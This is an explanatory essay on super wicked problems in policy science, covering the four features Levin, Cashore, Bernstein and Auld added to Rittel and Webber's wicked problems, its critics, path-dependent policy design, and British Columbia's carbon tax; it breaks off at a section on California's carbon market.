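# Super wicked problems: from climate policy to AI governance

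## Wicked problems and the four added features

A super wicked problem is a policy problem with four features: time is running out, those who cause the problem also seek to solve it, no central authority can deal with it, and policies discount the future irrationally. The political scientists Kelly Levin, Benjamin Cashore, Steven Bernstein and Graeme Auld introduced the term in 2007 to describe climate change. They wanted to understand why governments that accept the science of warming keep failing to act on it, and what kind of policy might work anyway. They have since applied the term to the COVID-19 pandemic. A newer question is whether it also fits AI governance. The term extends an older one, "wicked problem", which came out of an argument about planning in the 1960s and 1970s.

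### Rittel and Webber's ten properties

*The Super Wicked Problem of Donald Trump*, by the legal scholar Lazarus (2020), traces the term "wicked problem" to Horst Rittel, a professor of design methodology who used it in the 1960s. In 1973, Rittel and his colleague Melvin Webber formally defined it in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They argued against the ideal of government as a control system in which planners continuously search out goals, forecast changes, invent strategies, compare expected outcomes, monitor results and correct errors. They thought such a system was unattainable and doubted that anyone should want it. Their argument also counted against the standard policy analysis techniques of the time, including cost-benefit analysis.

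Rittel and Webber listed ten properties that make a problem wicked. In the post *can AI solve “wicked problems”?*, Levine, who teaches public policy, traces the difficulty to knowledge, moral choice, and the responsibility of whoever decides. A city where many students leave school reading poorly can illustrate all ten properties.

Half of the properties mainly concern knowledge. The problem has no definitive formulation, since poor reading may come from teaching methods, crowded classes, hunger or families that move every year. It is a symptom of other problems, perhaps of rents in the city. Planners can choose among explanations, and their choice largely determines the remedy, so a planner who blames hunger will serve breakfast rather than retrain teachers. Nobody can list all the possible remedies. Every case is unique, so a programme's success in one city is weak evidence that it will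 work in the next.

Choosing a remedy is a moral choice because remedies are good or bad rather than true or false, and parents who want different things from a school will judge them differently. The problem has no stopping rule, since there is no reading score at which the city can declare it solved. No test of a remedy is conclusive either, because the consequences continue for decades as the pupils grow up and find work.

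The last two properties concern responsibility. Planners cannot learn by trial and error without consequences, since a child goes through the early grades only once. They also have "no right to be wrong", because they are held responsible for what a failed programme does to pupils, whereas scientists are not blamed for publishing a hypothesis that later fails.

Levine points out that many people now imagine AI as something like the planning system that Rittel and Webber rejected. A large language model might ease the knowledge problems by modelling a large part of society. Levine worries that people would then accept its answers to the moral questions too, because it answers instantly and at low cost.

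### Why four more features

*Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) found the ten properties useful but objected that they "arguably" describe most policy problems. If schools, terrorism and the climate all qualify, the label does little to help an official choose how to analyse any one of them. The same four researchers returned to this complaint in *Managing pandemics as super wicked problems* (Auld, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021), where they described their own features as picking out a narrow range of especially harmful problems for which tools such as cost-benefit analysis are a bad fit. They derived those features from the climate case, so it is unclear how many other problems share them.

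The term comes from "Playing It Forward", a paper the four presented at a conference in the spring of 2007. They did not publish their full argument until 2012, in *Policy Sciences*, the journal that had published Rittel and Webber. By then Lazarus had already brought the idea to a legal audience in a 2009 law review article, which credited the conference paper.

**Time is running out.** In most policy fights, the losing side can try again. The effort to bring universal health care to the United States failed in 1993, and its supporters tried again under President Obama with more success. Such defeats can cause considerable suffering, as Auld and colleagues acknowledge, but supporters can return in five or ten years and face much the same problem. Climate change gets harder to address with delay. Lazarus explains that carbon dioxide persists and accumulates, so each year of delay requires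 steeper cuts later, and the economic damage from warming may weaken a society's will to make them. Legislators can compromise between two lobbies, but the effect on the climate will depend on the resulting emissions, whatever the merits of the compromise.

The deadline therefore comes from physical evidence rather than the electoral calendar. In 2012 Levin and colleagues cited a six-year-old estimate that the world had roughly ten years to bring emissions to a peak. Emissions did not peak in that time, which is a reason to read the feature as a claim that delay raises costs and risks, and not as a single date after which nothing helps. For a pandemic, Auld and colleagues put the time available for an effective response at days or even hours.

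**Those who cause the problem also seek to solve it.** In climate politics, everyone who campaigns for lower emissions also emits, whereas disputes over abortion or a military intervention have recognisable sides. According to figures cited by Levin and colleagues, homes generate roughly 17 percent of carbon dioxide emissions in the United States and passenger vehicles another 20 percent. A household can buy an efficient car and renewable electricity and still cause emissions through much of what it does in a day. In a pandemic, people spread a virus through the same social and economic ties from which they benefit.

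Lazarus lists a different feature in this place. He argues that the countries most responsible for warming will suffer least from it in the near term, so the early damage gives them little reason to act. Levin and colleagues are describing complicity, which would remain even if the harm fell evenly.

**No central authority.** States have no government above them, which makes any global agreement hard. Levin and colleagues add that the choices that matter for the climate are also spread across economic sectors and levels of government, and many are made outside public authorities. For example, the European Union built one carbon market, while groups of American states and Canadian provinces set up their own. Lazarus adds that no authority lasts as long as the problem, because officials change every few years while greenhouse gases and their consequences last for decades or centuries.

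In the 2012 wording, central authority is "weak or non-existent", so the problem can have this feature to different degrees. The World Health Organization, for example, can classify a threat and advise on it, but it cannot direct national health agencies. Still, Auld and colleagues note that a government that controls its borders can do more by itself against a disease than against greenhouse gases.

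**Policies discount the future irrationally.** Levin and colleagues present this feature as partly a result of the other three. Governments commit to making cuts later, often with little or no immediate effect, and some expect cheaper technology to make the cuts easier by then. As the date approaches, they again give more weight to the short-term costs and put off the cuts. The Durban climate talks of December 2011 produced a plan to negotiate a legal framework that might not take effect until 2020, after the date by which scientists said emissions had to peak.

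### How a plan reverses itself

Behavioural economists call this pattern time-inconsistent preferences when it occurs in individuals. People's preferences reverse as a date approaches, so they put off a sacrifice when it falls due. Discounting means giving a future cost or benefit less weight than a present one, and whether people keep to a plan depends on how that weight changes with the length of the delay.

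Suppose someone divides the value of anything t years away by 1 + t, a simple form of what economists call hyperbolic discounting. A measure will cost 60 and bring a benefit of 100 a year later. Five years before the cost is due, this person counts it as 60/6, or 10, and the benefit as 100/7, or about 14.3, and so plans to act. On the due date, the cost counts as the full 60 and the benefit, still a year away, as 100/2, or 50, so the person postpones, even though neither the measure nor the information about it has changed. The preference switches half a year before the due date, when the cost and benefit both count as 40.

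A constant discount rate never produces this reversal. At a rate r, each year of delay divides a value by (1 + r). Postponing the whole measure divides its cost and benefit by the same number, so whichever was larger stays larger.

| Way of discounting | Five years ahead (cost, benefit) | On the day (cost, benefit) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| amount/(1 + t) | 10, 14.3 | 60, 50 | Plan to act, then postpone |
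| Constant 10% a year | 37.3, 56.4 | 60, 90.9 | Act at both dates |
| Constant 100% a year | 1.9, 1.6 | 60, 50 | Refuse at both dates |

The bottom row shows how impatience differs from inconsistency. Someone who discounts at 100 percent a year is extremely impatient and sees the same figures on the day as the person in the top row, but never planned to act. The person in the top row promises to act but then doesn't. On that day, a new promise to act in five years looks as attractive as the old one did, so the cycle can start again.

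Levin and colleagues compare the situation to smoking. Smokers know the likely harm and smoke anyway, and they care far more about whether they have a cigarette now or tomorrow than about whether they have one in a year or a day after that. A reformed smoker who understands this can pay someone on Monday to hide the cigarettes on Thursday, when the craving will be strong. Levin and colleagues want policy to "constrain our future selves" in a similar way for whole societies. To do this, they look to path dependency, the way an early choice makes some later choices easier and others harder.

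### Irrational by what standard

Levin and colleagues borrow the smoker to show how commitments break down, but they differ from the behavioural economists on what counts as a failure. They apply a collective standard that starts from the problem as scientists have identified it. Almost no country or international agreement had policies consistent with the scientific evidence, they wrote, and "it is this fact we treat as irrational". They explicitly decline to argue that governments are irrational because they or their voters use the wrong discount rate. By 2021 the scientific standard had been added to the list of features itself. In an article from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy that year, Cashore's fourth feature is that policies discount the future irrationally "based on scientific evidence".

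A government can meet one standard and fail the other. One that discounted at a constant 100 percent would be consistent but would do almost nothing about the climate. A more patient government that chose a lower, more conventional constant rate, calculated that modest cuts were best, and delivered them on schedule would also be consistent. Both would still be irrational in Levin and colleagues' sense if the science shows that deeper cuts are needed. The researchers even suggest that debates over the "rational" discount rate may contribute to the inadequate response.

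Under this definition, a policy is irrational if it falls short of a goal people have already accepted, so the charge has much less force against someone who never accepted the goal. Climate science can estimate which emissions are compatible with a given limit on warming, but someone has to choose the limit. In the 2012 article, the limit is 2°C, a figure on which decision makers "generally agree".

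The word "tragedy" in the title of the 2012 article rests on the same idea. People collectively recognise that they must act soon to avoid catastrophe, but the immediate burden of changing their behaviour overwhelms the political system's ability to respond. The echo of Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) is deliberate, but the mechanism differs. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. Each herdsman, "as a rational being", seeks to maximise his own gain, so he adds another animal, because he keeps all the profit from it and shares the damage to the grass with everyone else. The herdsmen ruin the pasture although none of them has mistaken his own interests. Hardin proposed private or state ownership as a remedy. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom answered that many communities of herders and fishers had made their own rules and kept their resource going. Both saw the task as designing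 institutions that control who may use a local resource, and how much.

A single owner of the whole pasture would escape Hardin's trap, because that owner would bear all the damage from overgrazing. But the owner could still resolve every autumn to thin the herd in spring, and put it off every spring. This procrastination is closer to what Levin and colleagues mean when they describe democratic politics as partly a set of "battles we are waging against ourselves". Climate change also involves Hardin's trap, as their remarks on cooperation between states acknowledge, so a remedy for one problem may leave the other in place.

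Cashore and Bernstein later separated the two ideas further in *Bringing the Environment Back In*. They distinguish four ways of conceiving an environmental problem, and the commons is only one of them. A summary of Cashore's argument from the International Public Policy Association places climate change in a different category, problems in which one goal has to take priority over the others. "Tragedy" there refers instead to the analysts, who keep proposing to enhance people's material interests as the solution when Cashore sees the pursuit of those interests as the cause.

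## Deciding whether a problem is super wicked

Levin and colleagues gave no rules for applying the four features to problems other than climate change. To apply them, an analyst has to turn each feature into a question that evidence could answer. The table does this for climate change and US health-care reform.

| Feature | Question | Climate change | US health-care reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is running out | Would a later attempt come too late? | Yes, for some damage | No, reformers failed in 1993 and tried again |
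| Causers as solvers | Do the people seeking a remedy add to the harm? | Yes, through everyday energy use | Mostly no |
| No central authority | Does every body that could act lack power over the whole problem? | Yes | No, Congress can legislate for the country |
| Irrational discounting | Do policies keep falling short of an accepted goal because governments put off action? | Yes | Unclear, since the parties dispute the goal |

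Health-care reform fails the test mainly because its supporters could try again. But people may die without treatment in the meantime, and waiting also made reform harder. Levin and colleagues describe how a tax exemption for hospital plans in the 1930s led employers, hospitals and doctors to organise around private insurance, which made universal coverage harder to achieve at each stage.

Health care does not meet the criterion that time is running out, even though delay was increasingly harmful, because the obstacles were laws and interest groups rather than a physical deadline. The best evidence for this criterion would therefore be a physical or biological process that continues whatever people decide, such as a gas accumulating in the atmosphere. Without such a process, the analyst has to judge whether a social change could become just as hard to undo.

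The second feature is that the people trying to solve the problem also help cause it. To check for it, an analyst would compare a breakdown of who produces the harm with a list of who is trying to reduce it, and would have to decide how small a contribution to the harm counts. Doctors and employers keep the American insurance system running and also take part in attempts to reform it, so an analyst who sets a low threshold could say that health care has this feature too.

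Legal powers are the main evidence of whether a central authority exists. Levin and colleagues point out that 41 senators can block a bill that 59 support, but Congress has the power to pass a health-care law and eventually did. In less clear cases, an analyst has to decide whether an authority that fails to act lacks the power or only the will.

Irrational discounting is probably the hardest feature to establish. The analyst needs a goal that people have accepted and a record of whether they kept earlier promises as these fell due. Canada's last-minute withdrawal in 2011 from the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty with binding emission targets, is weak evidence of irrational discounting. A different party had come to power since Canada ratified the treaty, and a new government that never wanted the targets was not giving up a goal of its own. Levin and colleagues cite the withdrawal to show how easily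 a parliamentary system can reverse a policy.

### How few problems meet the full definition

The political scientist B. Guy Peters argued in 2017 that few of the problems facing governments are wicked in Rittel and Webber's full sense. He used food policy, which he had earlier called wicked himself, to show how easy it is to misapply the term. People disagree about genetically modified crops and food safety, but the underlying question of how to produce enough safe and nutritious food for a growing population is fairly clear. Having enough for people to eat is even something like a true solution. Peters admitted to conceptual stretching, the political scientist Giovanni Sartori's term for applying a concept to more cases at the expense of its precision.

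He also conceded that other people might score food policy differently. For example, someone who objects to modified crops may deny that a plentiful supply of them solves anything. Rittel and Webber's list has no coding rules, so two analysts can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a problem has a given property.

Peters also argued that many ordinary problems have some of the ten properties. For example, governments often act without a clear solution, and their programmes often have unintended effects. In *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, Newman and Head question the related assumption that scientific and technical problems are tame and social ones are wicked. They use three cases in which scientific knowledge is central.

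He also complained that the label has come to imply that government must solve the problem and can do so with the right policy, probably through forceful action from the centre. Decades of effort have eased poverty and crime without ending them. A government that promises a solution may be unable to deliver it and may lose public trust when it fails. Rittel and Webber themselves wrote that wicked problems "are never solved". Daviter (2017), in *Coping, taming or solving*, found that much of the later literature accepts this but then recommends administrative reforms so ambitious that they amount to attempts at a complete solution. The complaint applies less to Levin and colleagues because they write mostly of "ameliorating" super wicked problems, although a deadline still implies some standard for how much improvement is enough.

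Peters thought super wicked problems were more clearly distinct from other policy problems than wicked problems are, mainly because time can run out and partly because governments discount the future so heavily. His view is useful only if the four features are enough to identify a super wicked problem. The philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos (2025), in *De lömska lömska problemen*, take the definition to require fourteen properties, the four features plus Rittel and Webber's ten. Peters doubted that even climate change has all ten, so the standard example might not meet that definition. Since Levin and colleagues wanted a narrower category than the ten properties gave them, an analyst should probably test for the four and treat the ten as background.

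### What expert surveys can show

Peters also placed questions in a survey of experts on politics and government run by the Quality of Government Institute at the University of Gothenburg. The rather general questions were about how wicked, or at least how difficult to manage, the experts considered environmental problems, social policy problems and policy-making in general. The ratings were around 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the experts rated environmental problems no more wicked than social ones. Answers differed little between regions of the world. Peters's article does not give the exact wording of the questions or the number of respondents.

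Peters called this attempt "extremely preliminary", and it is weak evidence against the super wicked category. One respondent may have been thinking of river pollution and another of the climate. An average of 4.5 could mean that most experts chose 4 or 5, or that half chose 2 and half chose 7. Some may have taken "wicked" to mean "difficult". Peters proposed to check this in a larger study by giving only half of the respondents a description of the concept.

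In *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, Peters and Tarpey (2019) reported a fuller survey of policy experts, who saw few policy problems, if any, as having all the attributes of wickedness. Peters and Tarpey concluded that the concept does not work as a strict category, although knowing which attributes a problem has can still help people understand it and design a response.

Perceptions are better evidence for some properties than for others. If experts cannot agree on what a problem is, that is a reason to think it has no definitive formulation. But carbon dioxide accumulates whatever policy experts believe. A survey finding that officials feel no urgency would help explain why they delay, but it would not show that they have time to spare.

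### Whether the definition favours central control

The phrase "no central authority" describes a fact about climate politics, but Peters thought it also implied that the problem needs one. He thought this assumption reflected the dominance of climate change in the discussion and the weakness of the global institutions that deal with it. Elinor Ostrom's work on polycentricity (many overlapping centres of authority) suggests that people can also handle difficult problems through less centralised arrangements. Some studies of poverty in developing countries also support very local action.

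The 2012 article's wording supports the objection, since it refers to "the central authority needed to address" the problem, but its recommendations mostly do not. Levin and colleagues expect that even a strong global agreement would have to work through programmes at many levels, "wherever sufficient authority can be generated". They advise analysts to look at American states and congressional committees before assuming that a jurisdiction-wide law is the best place to start. They also reject single, sweeping policies that require everyone to change at once.

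Levin and colleagues disagree with Ostrom about limiting who may use a shared resource. They call it a "tragic mistake" to apply that principle to super wicked problems, because a solution has to include everyone. A fishing village can exclude outsiders from its waters, but a group of countries that cuts its emissions is still exposed to everyone else's. Their argument calls for wide participation, which many separate authorities could in principle achieve.

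The evidence Daviter reviews gives no general reason to prefer either centralised or decentralised authority. When Sweden decentralised its wildlife management and gave local interests more say in decisions, researchers found that deliberation got worse. Other research found that centralisation overloads the people at the top, who can attend to only a few issues at a time. An analyst can therefore record that a problem lacks a central authority without concluding that somebody should create one.

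### Whether the features are independent

Irrational discounting is partly a result of the other three features, so an analyst who finds all four has fewer than four independent pieces of evidence. Discounting may also add to the shortage of time, because governments that keep putting off action use up the time they have.

One reply is that the word "partly" allows discounting to have other causes. A national government can discount the future by putting off a pension reform that everyone knows it needs, although it has full authority to act and could still act next year. Conversely, states facing an urgent shared threat might cooperate in time. Because discounting and the other features can occur independently, an analyst learns something by checking for discounting separately.

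A more serious difficulty is that irrational discounting describes how governments respond to a problem, whereas the other features describe the situation they face. If governments began to cut emissions on the schedule scientists recommend, climate change would lose this feature before the atmosphere had changed. Including the response in the definition also risks circularity, because saying that governments neglect climate change because it is super wicked partly amounts to saying that they neglect it because they neglect it. The explanation has to come from the deadline, the complicity and the missing authority, together with whatever makes people's preferences reverse as a date approaches.

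### Unequal responsibility

Saying that those who cause a problem also seek to solve it can make everyone sound equally to blame. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that emissions per person are higher in wealthier countries, but they also contrast climate change with environmental problems that have "discrete antagonists and protagonists". Arrhenius and Roussos do name an antagonist, the fossil-fuel industry, and attribute part of the political conflict over climate change to its lobbying. A company that sells oil and campaigns against climate laws helps cause the problem, but it is hard to describe that company as seeking a solution.

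Levine describes a related objection to talk of wicked problems in general. People who believe that capitalism is the root problem, and workers' control the solution, may see such talk as "a ham-handed justification of the status quo". Levine adds that someone who blames state coercion could say the same. The objection depends on identifying one main culprit, and people who raise it will disagree about what that culprit is.

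A problem can have this feature even when some people contribute more to the harm than others, because the feature requires only that the people seeking a solution also contribute. The division of responsibility still matters for policy. If a few firms produce most of the harm, a government could regulate them over their objections, but if the harm comes from millions of households, it needs the consent of many of the people whose behaviour it wants to change. Analysts who find this feature should therefore also report how responsibility is divided.

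### Dropping the label or grading it

Some critics want to abandon the concept of wickedness altogether. In *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, Turnbull and Hoppe (2019) argue that the policy sciences already had better ways to describe public problems before 1973. They replace wickedness with "problematicity", the distance between the people who inquire into a problem. This distance is mainly political and appears in their ideas, interests, institutions and practices. A problem is highly problematic only when the people involved keep so much distance between them that they cannot reach even partial answers. Practitioners can break the problem into smaller questions, closing some and opening others. For example, two parties that will never agree on a carbon tax might agree on a stricter building code.

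This account explains political conflict well, but it leaves out much of what Levin and colleagues wanted to explain. Parties that agree completely can still act too late, and so can one person with no political opponent. If the sole owner of a pasture puts off thinning the herd every spring, the pasture deteriorates.

Arrhenius and Roussos make two objections to the original list. They argue that Rittel and Webber compared social problems with a caricature of science and engineering, and underestimated what social scientists can learn. Every motorway is unique, but so is every patient, and doctors still learn from one patient how to treat another. The economists Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee won a Nobel prize in 2019 for using field experiments to study how to reduce poverty. Arrhenius and Roussos also find the criteria so vague that they cover every social problem if read broadly and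 almost none if read narrowly. People may then believe that they agree or disagree when they are using "wicked" in different senses.

Their point about experiments applies less well to the four features. Researchers can test a subsidy in some villages and compare them with others, but they have no second atmosphere with lower emissions to compare with ours. Their complaint about vagueness applies better, since Levin and colleagues never say how little power a central authority must have to count as "weak".

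A third group keeps the idea and treats wickedness as a matter of degree. John Alford and Brian Head made this case in a 2017 paper, which the Australia and New Zealand School of Government summarised in *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021). Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered*, argues that a yes-or-no label has limited practical use because researchers need to know how wicked their problem is and in what respects. Pérez-Ortiz places problems on two scales: how well people understand the causes, and how far they agree on the goals. Turning the turbines in a wind farm to produce the most energy is easy on both scales. Cameras that catch poachers work as intended, but they also record local people, so the difficulty is agreeing on the goals. With coral reef restoration, most people share the goal, but nobody knows how the ecosystem will respond. Using AI to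 manage fertiliser, water and pests on farms is difficult on both scales, because its long-term effects are uncertain and large agribusinesses and smallholders want different things from it.

A similar scheme by Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco, summarised in ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), assesses problems by how complex the system is and how far stakeholders diverge. It recommends more analysis and coordination when the system is complex, and more attention to trust and legitimacy when stakeholders diverge.

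Neither pair of scales measures how much time is left to act. People could understand a reef well, agree to save it and still start too late. Pérez-Ortiz lists the four super wicked features as separate markers, which can also vary by degree. An analyst could grade each feature, but adding up the grades would hide the most important differences. A flood threatening a well-governed city might get the same total as a slow dispute between states over fishing rights, although the city needs to act quickly and the states need somewhere to negotiate.

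## Designing climate policies that last and spread

Levin and colleagues advise analysts of super wicked problems not to start by comparing the costs and benefits of possible policies. Such comparisons usually take people's preferences as fixed, but a climate policy has to work for decades, and in that time it can change what people want and who has power. Researchers normally use path dependency to explain how an old choice limits later ones. Levin and colleagues want governments to make choices now that will limit later ones in useful ways.

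### Reasoning forward from a policy

They call their method applied forward reasoning. The analyst asks what chain of events each policy could plausibly set off, and chooses policies on that basis. This is less demanding than forecasting, because the analyst needs only a believable account of how each step would lead to the next.

Suppose a government pays colleges to teach people to install solar panels. The graduates need work, so they and the colleges have a reason to support policies that encourage households to buy panels. A standard evaluation would count the graduates' wages and perhaps the energy saved, but it could easily miss this new political support. The training would not build that support if too few households wanted panels and the graduates found other jobs.

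A chain can also start with a policy that seems unrelated to the climate. American schools depend heavily on local property taxes, so families who can afford it move to suburbs with well-funded schools and then drive to work. A statewide minimum of funding per pupil might reduce that traffic. This change alone would have little effect on families who have already settled, so Levin and colleagues look for combinations of policies.

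They also recommend looking at the details of existing policy, because officials can lower a speed limit from 60 to 55 miles an hour far more easily than change the goals of transport policy. In the American health-care reform, for example, a committee added a provision that let young people stay on their parents' insurance until age 26. Families who used it had an immediate reason to defend it.

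### Three questions and four processes

Levin and colleagues then put three diagnostic questions to each candidate policy:

1. What can make reversal immediately difficult?
2. What can entrench support over time?
3. What can expand the population that supports the policy?

Making reversal difficult gives a policy time to build support, but it isn't essential if support grows quickly. Entrenchment and expansion are both necessary. A government can drop a policy that isn't entrenched when the costs fall due, and even a policy that lasts may succeed in one province while emissions rise everywhere else.

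Four path-dependent processes can supply the answers.

| Process | What happens | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | The policy is durable from the start, for example because repeal needs a supermajority | Immediate difficulty of reversal |
| Self-reinforcing process | The cost of reversing the policy rises over time | Entrenchment |
| Increasing returns | The benefits to those the policy covers grow over time | Entrenchment and expansion |
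| Positive feedback | New groups join, and their joining strengthens the first group's support | Entrenchment and expansion |

Expansion can conflict with entrenchment. If a policy's benefits are valuable only while few people have them, the first beneficiaries will try to keep others out. A government that cuts their benefits to attract newcomers may lose their support as it gains that of the newcomers.

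Supporters of a climate policy don't need to share a motive. Environmental groups backed voluntary registries of greenhouse gas emissions as a step towards compulsory limits, while companies wanted a later law to reward them for early cuts. Companies that already face regulation may also want their competitors to face the same rules. But companies that support one climate policy may oppose another. BP and Shell were early supporters of emissions trading, yet both lobbied the British government against European fuel rules that would have penalised oil from Canada's oil sands.

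Several American states passed climate measures by delaying their costs or making them hard to see. Levin and colleagues accept this as a way to establish a policy before it requires much of anyone, though they leave the mechanics to later research. The tactic is risky because governments with time-inconsistent preferences refuse to pay costs they have postponed. It can work only if the policy has gained enough supporters by the time the costs arrive.

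### How private health insurance became entrenched

The 2012 article's most detailed example is the 1930s tax exemption for American hospital plans, in which path dependency worked against reformers. Members of these plans, which became Blue Cross, paid in advance for hospital care they might need later. The exemption was a small change in tax policy, and nobody intended it to determine the future of American health care.

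Lock-in came first, because repeal would have taken a popular benefit away from members. A self-reinforcing process followed as employers, hospitals and doctors learned to run a complicated private system, which made switching to another more costly. There were also increasing returns, as colleges trained accountants and other staff for the industry, which reduced insurers' training costs, and covered employees came to see the value of their insurance.

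Positive feedback then spread the system. Workers without insurance saw what others had, asked for it and joined, which strengthened existing members' support. Colleges expanded their courses to meet demand, which produced more people whose jobs depended on private insurance. Blue Cross membership rose from 600,000 in 1937 to about 6 million in 1940 and over 15 million in 1945. Eventually even conservative legislators preferred private insurance to a public system when it needed government money.

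The membership figures show how quickly a modest policy can spread, but they don't isolate the effect of the tax exemption. Wartime wage controls, for example, encouraged employers to compete for workers by offering insurance instead of higher pay. Blue Cross also immediately offered members something they wanted. Many climate policies, by contrast, impose a cost first, so their designers have to create an immediate benefit.

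### Small steps or one large law

Levin and colleagues classify policy changes by their size and by whether they accumulate. A large reform can look like a transformation until the next government repeals it. Small changes can cancel out, as when one government raises a fuel tax and another lowers it. Levin and colleagues think researchers have neglected progressive incrementalism, in which small policy steps in one direction add up to a large change.

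In his 2009 article, Lazarus argued for binding national legislation. He thought the US Congress might soon pass a climate law, but worried that later politicians could weaken it through amendments, budget cuts, delayed rules and lax enforcement. They would be tempted to do so because the costs would come decades before most of the benefits. He wanted Congress to protect the law from people with short-term interests by making it hard to weaken and easier to strengthen.

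Levin and colleagues replied that a law requiring everyone to change at once will usually fail to win enough support, and that if it passes, the shock may provoke so much resistance that officials cannot carry it out. They added that the designers of large laws rarely plan how to make the requirements stricter over time. This criticism applies less to Lazarus, who wanted a law that later governments could strengthen. Both sides want to bind future governments, but Lazarus relies more on legal rules, while Levin and colleagues rely more on people who would lose from repeal. Their point about winning support fits the later failure of the American Power Act, the Senate's 2010 climate bill.

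It is harder to say whether small steps can be fast enough. Blue Cross grew tenfold in three years, but a provision in the Endangered Species Act of 1973 requiring federal agencies to keep species viable did not change forestry in the Pacific Northwest until the 1990s. Levin and colleagues tell analysts to choose only policies that could plausibly change behaviour before time runs out, and warn against relying on changes in social norms, which can take decades or centuries.

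This condition is sensible but hard to apply with their method. An analyst who has only a plausible chain of events may not be able to tell whether it will take five years or twenty. For a problem with a physical deadline, that difference can decide whether the policy is worth choosing.

### What COVID-19 added

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, evidence suggested that the virus spread easily on surfaces, and Thailand required the installation of foot-operated lifts. Later research found that surfaces were not the main route. By then Thailand had spent the money, and reversing course was impractical. Auld and colleagues use the lifts as an example of a government locking in the wrong part of a policy. The goal of saving lives should have been hard to change, while the equipment should have been easy to change.

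They therefore added a fourth diagnostic question in 2021, about whether what a government has locked in still serves the aim. The 2012 article had already described a similar mistake in California, where early wind subsidies supported cheap turbines that performed badly, which helped spread the belief that alternative energy was unreliable.

Auld and colleagues want governments to build thermostatic institutions, which adjust a policy's settings as conditions change so that its goal stays fixed. A central bank with an inflation target, for example, raises or lowers interest rates as prices change, and its independence protects it from politicians who want lower rates before an election. A thermostatic institution needs a trigger for adjustment and enough protection to survive unpopular decisions.

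South Korea had built something similar after an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, by giving its disease control agency more scientific capacity and more freedom to make policy. During COVID-19, the country published detailed figures on infections and deaths, partly so that the public would accept frequent changes in the rules. The British government's scientific advisory group, by contrast, had no clear statement of which health goals to pursue or how to weigh them against the economy.

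These comparisons are suggestive at best. Auld and colleagues claim only that such institutions correlate with quick changes in policy, and they wrote after early results were known. A recent epidemic may also have made South Koreans more willing to follow instructions, however their institutions were designed.

The advice needs some adjustment for climate change because climate science is better established than the science of a new virus. A government can safely lock in some settings, such as rules that favour cycling over driving. Auld and colleagues suggest that thermostatic institutions might instead help governments keep long-term promises, such as reaching net zero emissions by 2050.

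### British Columbia's carbon tax

British Columbia's carbon tax was one of two policies that Levin and colleagues examined as attempts to build lasting support. The OECD working paper *The Political Economy of British Columbia's Carbon Tax* describes the original design. The province introduced the tax in July 2008 at 10 Canadian dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide and scheduled yearly increases of $5 until the rate reached $30 in 2012. It returned all the revenue by cutting personal and corporate income taxes.

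Levin and colleagues expected the tax cuts to keep businesses' support. They also expected revenue sharing with municipalities and school boards to make the tax harder to end, since these bodies would lose money if a government repealed it. The province ended the tax for consumers on 1 April 2025.

By then, successive governments had changed much of the design. They kept the rate at $30 for almost six years after 2012. If the $5 increases had continued, it would have reached $55 in 2017. That year a new government of the left-leaning New Democratic Party (NDP) announced further increases. But according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Changing Tack* (2017), the government also repealed the legal requirement to return the revenue. It raised the main corporate tax rate from 11 back to 12 percent as well. The economist Joel Wood warned in Maclean's, in *The NDP's carbon tax increase puts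 B.C. on a very different path* (2017), that this could split the coalition behind the tax.

The municipal revenue sharing had ended too. It was apparently a programme that refunded local governments' carbon tax payments for them to spend on climate projects. The Tyee's *Axed Climate Action Fund Worries Municipalities* (2021) reported that the province cancelled the programme, worth $8.4 million a year, in May 2021. Even before that, it gave municipalities little reason to defend the tax, because a town that lost both the tax and the refund would have been about as well off as before, although its climate projects might have lost their funding. Municipalities did object to losing the programme. In *CARIP Replacement Funding*, the Union of British Columbia Municipalities asked for a new programme with at least as much money, which did not have to come from a carbon tax.

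Meanwhile, the federal government had begun to require a minimum carbon price across Canada. The minimum rose from $20 a tonne in 2019 to $80 in 2024, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *A eulogy for carbon pricing*. British Columbia had taxed carbon for a decade without this requirement, but by 2024 its premier, David Eby, was promising to end the consumer tax if the federal government dropped the requirement.

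Prime Minister Mark Carney cut the federal consumer carbon tax rate to zero on 14 March 2025. *Carbon tax is dead, but B.C.'s budget mess is just beginning* (Shaw, 2025) pointed out that this did not directly affect British Columbia, which had its own carbon tax law. But it removed the legal obstacle to repeal. *BC Kills ‘Toxic’ Consumer Carbon Tax in One Day* (MacLeod, 2025) reported that the provincial legislature then passed the repeal in less than 24 hours, and nobody voted against it at the final reading.

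Eby argued that British Columbia could not be the only province with a significant carbon tax and expect its goods to compete. The federal law had extended carbon pricing to other provinces, but in the framework's terms, it had not expanded the population supporting the policy enough to keep it there.

The province also kept the income-tax cuts introduced with the carbon tax, so taxpayers could get rid of the tax without giving up their compensation. People with low incomes lost a credit worth $504 a year. The B.C. government (2025) estimated that ending the tax and the credit would cost it $1.99 billion in the coming year, but it repealed the tax anyway.

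Industrial carbon pricing stayed in place in April 2025. In an earlier B.C. government statement (2025), Eby said that support for the consumer tax had gone but that large emitters should keep paying. Drivers could see the consumer tax in the price of petrol, which it raised by about 17 cents a litre. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), comparing Australia and Canada, attributes the risk of backlash against carbon pricing partly to a perception that it is unfair, coercive and a project of elites. That would help explain why a government found it easier to keep charging factories than households.

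The tax was fairly durable, lasting almost seventeen years. Its end is a weak test of the original design because governments had already removed several features that Levin and colleagues relied on. But those removals show that there is a gap in their account. Supporters may fight open repeal, but a government can first take away their benefits one at a time until they have little left to defend.

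A new provincial government has since gone further. *Doerkson’s Mandate Letters Aim to Reverse NDP’s Actions* (MacLeod, 2026) described the new premier's plans to undo his predecessors' policies. *Experts warn B.C. government's repeal of CleanBC targets risks undermining Canada's climate* (Joveski, 2026) reported on 4 December that the government was repealing the targets in the province's climate plan. A thermostatic institution can adjust how a target is reached, but it needs separate protection against a government that rejects the target.

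### California's carbon market

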